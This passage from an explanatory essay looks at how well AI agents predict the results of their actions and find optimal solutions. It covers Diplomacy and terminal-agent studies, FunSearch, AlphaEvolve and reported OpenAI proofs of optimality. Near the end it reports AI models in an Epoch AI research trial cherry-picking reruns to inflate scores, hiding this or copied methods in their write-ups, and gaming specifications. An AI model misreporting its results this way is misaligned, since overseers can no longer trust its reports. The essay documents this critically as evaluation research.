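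The harm to an agent that can revise its plan is probably smaller than the drop from 65.0% to 42.2% suggests. The replayed plan stayed the same for ten phases whatever happened, while the agent playing the real game saw each new board before it gave orders. The agent also never used the simulation to compare options, so this experiment mainly tests how realistic the simulation was.

In another experiment, Ni and colleagues did use predictions to choose the agent's orders. At each movement phase, DipNet proposed up to ten sets of orders. A smaller language model predicted the board that would follow each set, and a simple formula scored each predicted board by counting supply centres and surviving units. When the model was given the other players' orders, the agent gained more centres as the number of proposed sets grew. With ten sets, it did nearly as well as an agent that used the rules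 program to predict the boards.

When the model did not know the other players' orders, choosing among candidate orders brought almost no gain. As the number of candidates rose to 32, the predicted advantage of the chosen orders kept growing, but their real advantage did not. An imperfect verifier causes the same problem when it gives the top score to an overrated answer.

This is strong causal evidence that accurate prediction improves choices. The agent, the source of its candidates, the scoring formula and the number of predictions were the same in both conditions, so neither extra computation nor a larger set of candidates can explain the difference. But no real player knows the other players' secret orders, so the experiment doesn't show that a world model would help under normal conditions. Even a perfect predictor would have found only the orders with the highest score after one phase,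 so orders that sacrificed a centre to win two later would have scored badly.

Ni and colleagues also replaced the agent's orders with alternatives. When this did not change the next board, Qwen3-8B still predicted a difference 59.6% of the time if it was not given the other players' orders, and 29.4% of the time if it was. It may have made its predictions as if the opponents acted differently for each version of the agent's orders. GPT-6-Sol, which they prompted without further training, often gave different predictions for the same prompt. Such errors are especially harmful when an agent compares two actions because they do not cancel out, unlike the ten minutes added to both of the courier's routes.

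Other people's actions matter less when the agent's own action largely determines the result. Ni and colleagues found this in records from Polymarket, where people trade on the outcomes of future events. When a trader did nothing, knowing the other traders' orders made a small model's forecast of the price's direction about 22 percentage points more accurate, compared with only about one point when the trader placed a large order.

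### Training an agent to predict

Researchers can also train the agent itself to predict the results of its actions, instead of giving it a separate simulator. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the Qwen Team (2026) trained language models to predict how environments such as command-line terminals, websites and phone apps respond to an agent's actions. For example, the model had to write a terminal's output, given a command and everything that had happened before it.

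The full training had three stages. The models first learned from a very large collection of recorded interactions and specialist texts. They then learned from about 7,000 selected examples to reason about the next state before predicting it. In the last stage, reinforcement learning rewarded accurate predictions. A language model compared each prediction with the real response and supplied 90% of the reward, while programs that checked for exact correctness supplied the rest.

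The Qwen Team tested whether learning to predict makes a model a better agent by applying only the reinforcement-learning stage to a general model with 35 billion weights. During this stage, the model predicted one response at a time and never carried out a task. Its success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, rose from 33.25% to 39.55%. It also improved on six other benchmarks, some of which included kinds of tasks that the prediction training had not covered.

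The researchers then looked for steps where the model's reasoning trace contained an explicit prediction. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the share of correct predictions rose from 69.9% before the training to 78.3% after it. In one task, the agent had to configure a mail server that kept rejecting a message. Before the training, the agent wrongly predicted that changing the routing settings would be enough, and it ran out of time trying variations. After the training, the agent predicted that the server would reject the message before checking those settings, and it fixed the list of recipients instead.

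These results do not establish that better prediction caused the higher success rates, though the Qwen Team calls them "direct evidence" that it did. The same training improved both measures, and something else could have caused both improvements. Predicting a terminal's output requires general reasoning, knowledge of software and careful reading of a long history, all of which help an agent even if it never predicts anything. The Qwen Team makes this point when it explains why prediction is useful training. A better test would compare the model with a copy that received the same amount of reinforcement learning on a different task. The two accuracy figures also cover only the steps at which each version chose to write down a prediction, and one version's steps may have been easier to predict than the other's.

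A comparison between simulators gives better evidence that the quality of the predictions matters. The Qwen Team trained an agent in simulations of everyday computer work, comparing two models as the simulator. With Qwen3.6-Plus, which had no special training in prediction, the agent's score on one benchmark of such work hardly changed, from 47.9 to 47.8. With the larger version of Qwen-AgentWorld, the score rose to 55.0. The agent and training method were the same, so the difference must come from the simulator.

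### Choosing what to predict

An agent needs to know only some of what happens next. A model may predict all the shop signs, parked cars and pedestrians the courier will see at the next corner, but the useful fact may be that the street beyond is closed, which might not be visible from the corner.

Cai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction*, tested whether this matters. They trained copies of a model with 1.5 billion weights on the same recorded tasks in four text environments. Some copies first learned to predict the next observation, either in full or as a summary. Another version first learned to write short explanations, which were prepared in three steps. The model stated its beliefs about the environment and what it still needed to know before acting. A program then retrieved relevant evidence from the records. Finally, a larger model used this evidence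 to write an explanation that corrected the beliefs and answered the questions where it could. All the copies then learned to imitate successful agents.

| First stage of training | TextCraft | ScienceWorld | WebShop | ALFWorld | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7% | 70.2% | 94.5% | 33.3% | 61.1% |
| Predict the next observation | 31.3% | 79.8% | 83.0% | 30.2% | 59.6% |
| Predict a summary of it | 32.3% | 84.2% | 94.5% | 20.0% | 61.4% |
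| Explain what matters for the decision | 35.7% | 91.2% | 97.5% | 36.0% | 69.3% |

Learning to predict the next observation helped in ScienceWorld, hurt in WebShop and slightly lowered the overall success rate. Learning the decision-focused explanations raised the overall rate by 8.2 percentage points. Cai and colleagues found that the explanations kept their advantage when both methods used the same number of training tokens, so extra training text was not the reason. The explanations also worked better than lessons that the same larger model wrote in hindsight from the same evidence, which suggests that the larger model's help does not fully account for the gain.

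Predicting observations still helped when Cai and colleagues added reinforcement learning after the imitation stage. A model that had first learned to predict observations completed 67.2% of WebShop tasks, compared with 59.4% for one that had not. The decision-focused version reached 73.4%. The experiment shows that two kinds of training about the same environment can have very different effects on an agent's choices. It is not an argument against world models, because the explanations also describe what actions do.

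A simulator can be useful because it differs from reality. The Qwen Team trained a search agent in a simulator with made-up facts and search results that deliberately left out part of the answer. On a benchmark that requires collecting facts from the real web, this agent scored 50.3%, compared with 45.6% for one trained with a live search engine. The incomplete results had taught it to open pages instead of relying on the short previews. The design of the practice tasks probably mattered more here than accurate predictions of the real web.

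Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Editing World Model*, go further and question whether agents should predict tool responses at all. The results of web searches and software tests are hard to predict, and an agent can often get them by running the search or test. Their model instead predicts whether a proposed step will advance the task, explore usefully or lead nowhere. If it predicts that the step will lead nowhere, it rewrites the agent's reasoning and action before the agent acts.

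This method raised average scores on six benchmarks of search, terminal work and software engineering by 3.2 to 6.7 points over the strongest alternative. One alternative sampled three actions at each step and had a strong model choose between them. However, the editing model has 35 billion weights and learned partly from the output of even larger models. The gain was largest for an agent with 4 billion weights and smallest for one with 35 billion, so some of it probably came from a stronger model correcting a weaker one.

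This approach is also relevant to premise 2. Like the chess network in the previous section, the editing model estimates how useful a step will be without predicting the state that follows.

### Higher success rates and better solutions

Nearly all of these experiments measure success rates. An ALFWorld agent, for example, succeeds if it heats the right object within the allowed number of steps, even if many of those steps were unnecessary. A higher success rate therefore shows that more of the agent's plans work, but not that any of them are optimal.

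Ranking finished solutions bears more directly on optimality. Li and colleagues' survey describes FOREAGENT, a system for machine-learning problems in which testing a solution can take hours. It predicts which of two candidate solutions will do better and, if its confidence is high enough, runs only that one. The prediction cannot improve either solution because both already exist. The survey reports that the system saved substantial time, but this does not show that it found better solutions than testing both would have.

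*WMLLM* measures the quality of solutions in a task where an agent designs molecules. An evaluation program scores each molecule by combining five of its chemical properties. Every version of the agent could evaluate 3,000 molecules. With Qwen3-8B and tools for analysing molecules, the best molecule scored 4.071 on average. When the agent also had to predict each molecule's properties before evaluating it, the average rose to 4.329. The standard deviation between runs was only about 0.1, and neither version had additional training.

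This comparison rules out extra training and extra evaluations as explanations, but not extra computation, since the predicting agent also had to write its predictions. Without the tools, the benefit was much less clear. Prediction raised Qwen3-8B's best score from 4.088 to 4.150, which is well within the variation between runs, and lowered the older Qwen2.5-7B's best score from 3.966 to 3.935.

It is also unclear how the predictions helped. The agent had to write each molecule before its prediction, so the written prediction could not stop it from proposing that molecule. The predictions may have helped with later attempts, because the agent could learn from a wrong prediction which properties it had misjudged. In that case, it improved more by learning from its errors than by comparing predicted outcomes. The experiment also provides no optimum or bound to compare the scores with, so it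 shows that the agent found better molecules, but not how close they are to the best possible one.

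## Judged solutions, research trials and new algorithms

In the molecule experiment, a program could score every candidate. Most real decisions have no such program. If the courier wants to win more customers, nobody can list all the possible plans, calculate what each would earn and pick the best one. Researchers have instead asked people to judge language models' proposals, and have carried some of the proposals out to see what happens.

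### Plans scored by people

The Future Problem Solving Program International runs a competition in which teams of students write a plan for an open-ended problem. In 2023 the problem was how AI will affect the way people work, live, play and learn. In *Artificial Intelligence and the creative process*, Byrge, Guzik and Gilde (2025) compared three plans by OpenAI's GPT-4o with those of 68 teams from grades 7 to 9. GPT-4o received the same instructions as the students, including a six-step method that alternates between producing options and choosing among them. The evaluators did not know that any entries came from an AI.

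| Measure | Maximum | GPT-4o (3 entries) | Students (68 teams) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | 10 | 8.78 | 4.80 |
| Impact | 10 | 8.67 | 4.90 |
| Humaneness | 10 | 8.67 | 5.13 |
| Creative strength | 10 | 7.56 | 4.98 |
| Development of the action plan | 20 | 17.11 | 9.61 |
| Total | 60 | 50.78 | 29.42 |

One of GPT-4o's plans received the highest average score in the competition and another the third highest. GPT-4o's average for creative strength was 2.6 points higher than the students'. This difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.064), so Byrge and colleagues write that GPT-4o only matched the students, but three entries are too few to conclude that the two groups were equal. Another test in the same paper found a significant difference (p = 0.011).

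Byrge and colleagues also conclude that GPT-4o can think convergently, but the scores are weak evidence for this. The entry form had room only for a short summary and the finished plan, so the evaluators could not tell whether GPT-4o had compared several options or written down the first one. The effectiveness score was also just the evaluators' opinion, since nobody carried out the plans. And a plan can be much better than the average 13-year-old's and still be far from the best possible.

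Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Delivers Creative Output but Struggles with Thinking Processes*, tested the choosing step separately. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o were all more accurate than 61 human participants on the Remote Associates Test, the standard test of convergent thinking, in which the task is to find a word that goes with three others. The models' wrong answers were also closer in meaning to the three given words than people's were, which suggests that the models relied heavily on association. But the models made larger errors than people did when picking the most creative of several ideas.

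*MacGyver* (Tian, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023), an older benchmark, comes closer to measuring optimality. It contains 1,683 everyday problems, most of which require using an object in an unusual way, such as rolling out dough with a wine bottle. Human judges called a solution efficient if it had no unnecessary steps and the problem probably could not be solved in fewer. This roughly matches the first section's definition of "optimal", but it relies on judgement instead of proof.

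Of the 1,306 solvable problems, GPT-4 gave an efficient solution to 18.9% and a physically unworkable one, such as lifting an egg yolk with chopsticks, to 37.5%. On a sample of 323 problems, most of the models answered 35–42% correctly, compared with 65.1% for a randomly chosen person. Much of GPT-4's shortfall came from seldom recognising when a problem had no solution.

Tian and colleagues found that models often failed to foresee what an action would lead to. This supports premise 3 of the world-model argument for the models of 2023. But the models did better when the researchers told them to check whether each step was feasible and revise it if not, which suggests they could make some of the missing predictions, but only when prompted.

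Current models are far more capable, but their work can still fall short when people judge it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

### Ratings before and after an idea is tried

The score a judge gives a written proposal depends partly on how well the judge predicts its outcome. Chenglei Si, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Diyi Yang measured how much this matters for research ideas. In a 2024 study, experts had rated ideas from a language model as more novel than ideas from human researchers. In a 2025 follow-up, Si and colleagues recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each an idea from either the model or a human expert. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours carrying out the idea and wrote a short paper about the results. Other experts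 reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from.

Ratings of the model's ideas fell more than ratings of the human ideas on every measure, including novelty and effectiveness. The model's ideas lost their earlier lead, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures. Because researchers were assigned to ideas at random, the result is unlikely to be due to better researchers working on the human ideas. The model's proposals had apparently sounded better than they were, which is a reason to be cautious about GPT-4o's high scores in the student competition.

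Language models can also predict which research ideas will work. In 2025, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues showed models pairs of ideas from published papers and asked which had performed better in experiments. OpenAI's o3 did no better than guessing. But a version of GPT-4.1 that they trained on such comparisons and gave a tool for finding related papers was right 77% of the time. On ideas about language technology, it scored 64.4%, while human experts scored 48.9%, about the same as guessing. The human score suggests that this kind of forecasting is hard for everyone, and the gap between the two models suggests that training matters a lot.

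### Learning from predicted results

Forecasts are most useful when real trials are expensive. The aim of *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* was to train a language model, by reinforcement learning, to propose changes that make other language models learn better. Testing one proposal on a small model took about 45 hours on a leading AI chip. A typical training run would need 25,600 such tests, or about 1.15 million chip-hours, and would cost more than $16 million.

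The researchers therefore used a second language model as the grader. It used records of real experiments to predict how much each new proposal would help. The table shows the results of testing the resulting proposals in real experiments, on training tasks the researchers had set aside. A gain of 1 means the improved model predicted unseen text better by a thousandth of a bit per byte.

| Model proposing the changes | Average gain | Best gain of four proposals | Proposals that made things worse |
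|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | −7.94 | 11.39 | 70.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B with 300 experimental records in the prompt | 4.04 | 16.54 | 40.8% |
| GPT-6-sol | 6.51 | 8.79 | 52.5% |
| GPT-6-sol with the same records | 6.15 | 11.27 | 29.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B trained on predicted gains | 17.06 | 23.40 | 39.2% |

One model's proposals did harm on average before it was trained on predictions. After that training it was the best model in the comparison, so the predictions must have contained information about what works. But almost two in five of its proposals still made things worse.

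The first and third rows also show how much trials can make up for poor judgement. Before its training, Qwen's average proposal was much worse than GPT-6-sol's, but the best of its four proposals was better. Anyone who could run all four experiments would have done better with Qwen, although GPT-6-sol was the safer choice for a single attempt.

The predictions stayed reliable only because the researchers kept checking them. Reinforcement learning favours whatever the grader scores highly, including proposals the grader overrates. When the grader had only a fixed set of records, its rankings eventually became worse than random. The researchers largely prevented this by regularly running some of the proposals with the highest predicted gains and adding the real results to the records.

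### The search for a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether a model could carry out a whole research project, from having the idea to measuring the result. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had to invent a method for improving a language model after its pretraining. Each could use 3,000 hours of computing on AI chips, but not the internet. Epoch AI compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. SDPO came from a recent paper that neither model had seen.

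GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, by a generous assessment. It also made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% when Epoch AI compared the two methods after similar amounts of time. Even this small gain seems to have come from copying existing methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models reported better results than these. They had repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the highest scores. Results vary randomly from run to run, so this makes a useless method look good. The best of ten identical runs scores, on average, about 1.5 standard deviations above the true value. According to the records, both models knew that this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the network). It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its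 own.

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, did better but still did not match SDPO. Their training data probably included the paper, so their results are weak evidence of their ability to invent a method. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, but did not mention this in its write-up. Fable 5.1 started to build SDPO but stopped after several experiments went badly.

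Fable 5.1 had already come up with the best known option but rejected it, perhaps because its own version contained a mistake or because it relied on a few unrepresentative results. In this case, at least, the problem was the evaluating part of convergent reasoning, not a lack of ideas. The model failed at this even though it could run real experiments instead of depending on its own predictions. Owen and Bye similarly conclude that carrying out ideas remains a bottleneck. The trial covered only one research problem, so it does not measure how well these models do research in general.

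Fable 5 did much better on a research task whose results could be measured quickly and exactly. In *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, models had to shorten the time it takes to train a network on a single chip to recognise small pictures with 94% accuracy. According to the title, Fable 5 set the state of the art both in this task and in specification gaming, which means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. Quick trials can therefore help a model find better solutions, but also faults in the scoring.

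### Programs that write and test programs

Some systems are built entirely around cheap trials. Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an early one, FunSearch, in 2023. A person first writes a program that scores solutions and a simple program that constructs one. FunSearch then repeats the following steps:

1. It puts a few of the best programs so far into a prompt.
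2. A language model writes a new program based on them.
3. A computer runs the new program and scores the solution it constructs.
4. If the program works, FunSearch adds it to the collection that supplies later prompts.

FunSearch keeps several separate collections of programs so that one early success does not displace every other approach. It regularly empties the weakest collections and restarts them with good programs from the others.

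FunSearch's main result was about *cap sets*. A cap set is a set of points in a grid with three positions along each dimension, chosen so that no three of them lie on a line. The goal is to make the set as large as possible. In eight dimensions, the largest known set had 496 points, and FunSearch found one with 512. A computer can easily check that none of the 22 million ways to choose three of these points gives a line.

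Only 4 of 140 runs found this set, although each run tried a huge number of programs. At that rate, a single run of FunSearch would have about a 3% chance of finding it, and 100 runs would have about a 94% chance of finding it at least once. Given enough runs, FunSearch could therefore produce this particular result fairly reliably, even though its language model was a very unreliable source of record-breaking programs.

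AlphaEvolve, which Alexander Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2025, uses the same loop with stronger language models. It can change whole files of code instead of a single function, and it typically needs thousands of proposals instead of millions, so each test can take longer. One of its programs multiplies two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best earlier method for such matrices. Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known solution in about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%.

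Both systems compare programs by running them, so premise 2 of the world-model argument fails here, as it did with proof checkers. But finding 512 points and a method with 48 multiplications does not rule out 513 points or a method with 47.

### How a lower bound makes a method optimal

A *lower bound* is a proof that no solution can use less than a certain amount, such as the argument that no route to the courier's destination is shorter than six blocks. Until someone finds that argument, a six-block route is only the shortest one found so far, and the argument proves that it is optimal.

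Something very similar happened with matrix multiplication in autumn 2026. Matrices are tables of numbers, and the standard method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ multiplications. Volker Strassen reduced this to about n^2.81 in 1969, and by 2024 others had brought the exponent down to about 2.371. Many researchers expected it to reach 2 eventually. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that OpenAI published a method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, on 2 October, and a proof that no method can have a lower one on 24 November. Until that proof, the October method was only the best known, and its exponent had not been shown to be optimal.

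During those weeks, other mathematicians also proved that the kind of argument behind the October method could not give an exponent below 9/4. This did not yet establish a lower bound for all methods. Similarly, the courier could prove that no route along the main road is shorter than eight blocks, even though there are six-block routes elsewhere.

OpenAI published a second result of this kind on the same day, for the Fourier transform. The transform uses N measurements of a signal, such as a sound, to calculate the strength of each frequency in it. Calculating each frequency separately takes about N² operations. The standard method, the fast Fourier transform (FFT), takes about N log N. It dates from 1965 and runs in MRI scanners and mobile phones.

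Maier (2026), in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*, explains that the new proof concerns *linear circuits*, the standard theoretical model for this kind of calculation. A circuit consists of gates. Each gate takes two numbers that are already available, multiplies each by a constant and adds the results. The cost is the number of gates, and OpenAI proved that the smallest possible number is between

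c · N · (log N)^(1/2) and C · N · (log N)^(1/2 + ε)

where c is a fixed positive constant, ε can be any positive number, however small, and C depends on ε. In short, the transform needs about N times the square root of log N gates, and no fewer.

The lower bound has to cover every circuit, including those no one has thought of. The proof shows that if a circuit had too few gates, the table of numbers that defines the transform would be the sum of two simple tables, one in which many rows are combinations of a few others and one that is almost entirely zeros. OpenAI also proved that the transform's table cannot be split this way, so no such circuit exists. The proof never simulates a circuit or predicts how it would perform.

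Whether a method is optimal also depends on what the rules allow. In 1973 Jacques Morgenstern proved that about N log N gates are necessary if no constant in the circuit is larger than 1. The FFT meets this condition, so it was already optimal among such circuits, up to a constant factor. Dropping the condition allows more circuits, and some of them are better.

These bounds are also much looser than the optimality gap in the first section. They describe how the number of operations grows with problem size and ignore constant factors, so a method could use ten times as many gates as necessary at every size and still count as optimal. The matrix result gives a lower bound for each size, n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, but for 4-by-4 matrices this is only 12, too low to settle whether AlphaEvolve's 48 is the best possible.

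In practice, the FFT will probably remain in use. For a million measurements, log N is about 20 (in base 2) and its square root is about 4.5, so even without extra constant factors the new circuits could save at most a factor of about 4.5. Maier also points out that the circuit model leaves out data movement, which dominates in real programs.

### Multiplying whole numbers

OpenAI's October result on multiplying integers shows how different the situation is without a lower bound. Fast methods for multiplying large numbers use the Fourier transform. To multiply 12 by 34, for example, a computer can first find the column totals without carrying, which are 3, 10 and 8, and then carry the 1 to get 408. The transform lets the computer find the column totals without multiplying every digit of one number by every digit of the other.

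In 2019 David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven found a method for multiplying two n-digit numbers in about n log n steps. Many experts believed this was the best possible, but no one had proved it. OpenAI's model then found a method with slightly fewer steps. *What AI math is like* (2026) explains that the new method is "galactic", meaning it would be faster only for numbers far too large to occur in practice, and notes that it is already no longer optimal.

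No lower bound can match the October method, because a better method exists. But nobody could have inferred this from the October result alone, because the same company's record for matrices that month looked just like it and turned out to be optimal.

The Fourier transform had a similar intermediate step. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls that OpenAI's October method took about N(log N)^0.9999999999999 operations, though the number of nines is approximate. With that exponent and a million measurements, the method saves less than one operation in a trillion compared with N log N. Cook (2026), in *Faster Fourier Transform*, called it faster only in a very theoretical sense. The November result halved the exponent of the logarithm, although the tiny October improvement might reasonably have suggested that N log N was almost the limit. Aaronson, a theoretical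 computer scientist, was more surprised by the lower bounds than by the faster methods, because researchers had made so little progress on lower bounds in decades.

These results are hard to reconcile with the world-model argument's conclusion that language models give plausible answers but cannot be relied on for the best one. On matrix multiplication, experts found 2 the most plausible answer, but the correct answer was 9/4. An AI system found the method and proved that no better one exists. The results are weaker evidence against premise 3, because a proof does not show how the system arrived at it.

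### Why mathematics went better than research trials

The same generation of models produced the failures in Epoch AI's trial and hundreds of new theorems. One reason for the difference is the quality of the checking. The November proofs come with versions for the proof assistant Lean, which accepts or rejects a given proof the same way every time. Maier reports that an outsider rebuilt and rechecked the Fourier proof on a personal computer in about four hours. Si and colleagues needed more than 100 hours of a researcher's time to test a single idea, and the result was still a matter of opinion.

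Exact checking does not cover everything OpenAI has published. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines the October release, which contained papers on 372 open problems. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results. By the time the article was written, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. The three withdrawn papers had no Lean version and, according to Maier, contained a sign error. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release, repeats OpenAI's warning that some results without Lean proofs could have problems.

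Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the 372 are about 9% of those attempted. OpenAI describes only 63% of the 372 as fully solved, which is about 6% of the 4,000. Solving even 6% of these open research problems is extraordinary, but a mathematician who brings the model one such problem should expect it to fail.

The failures also add to the cost. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each published result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. If each failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, the total was more like $1,000 to $11,000 per result. That is still very little for a new theorem, but the cost is this low only because a failed proof wastes nothing but computing time. A courier company that tried ten plans for winning customers to find one that works might lose its existing customers.

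Unreported failures don't make a theorem less true, but they can change the result of a trial. OpenAI published its prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the October results, so outsiders cannot tell how many tries most of the results took, which makes the model's reliability hard to judge. In Epoch AI's trial, Fable 5's improvement disappeared once Owen and Bye took the unreported reruns into account.
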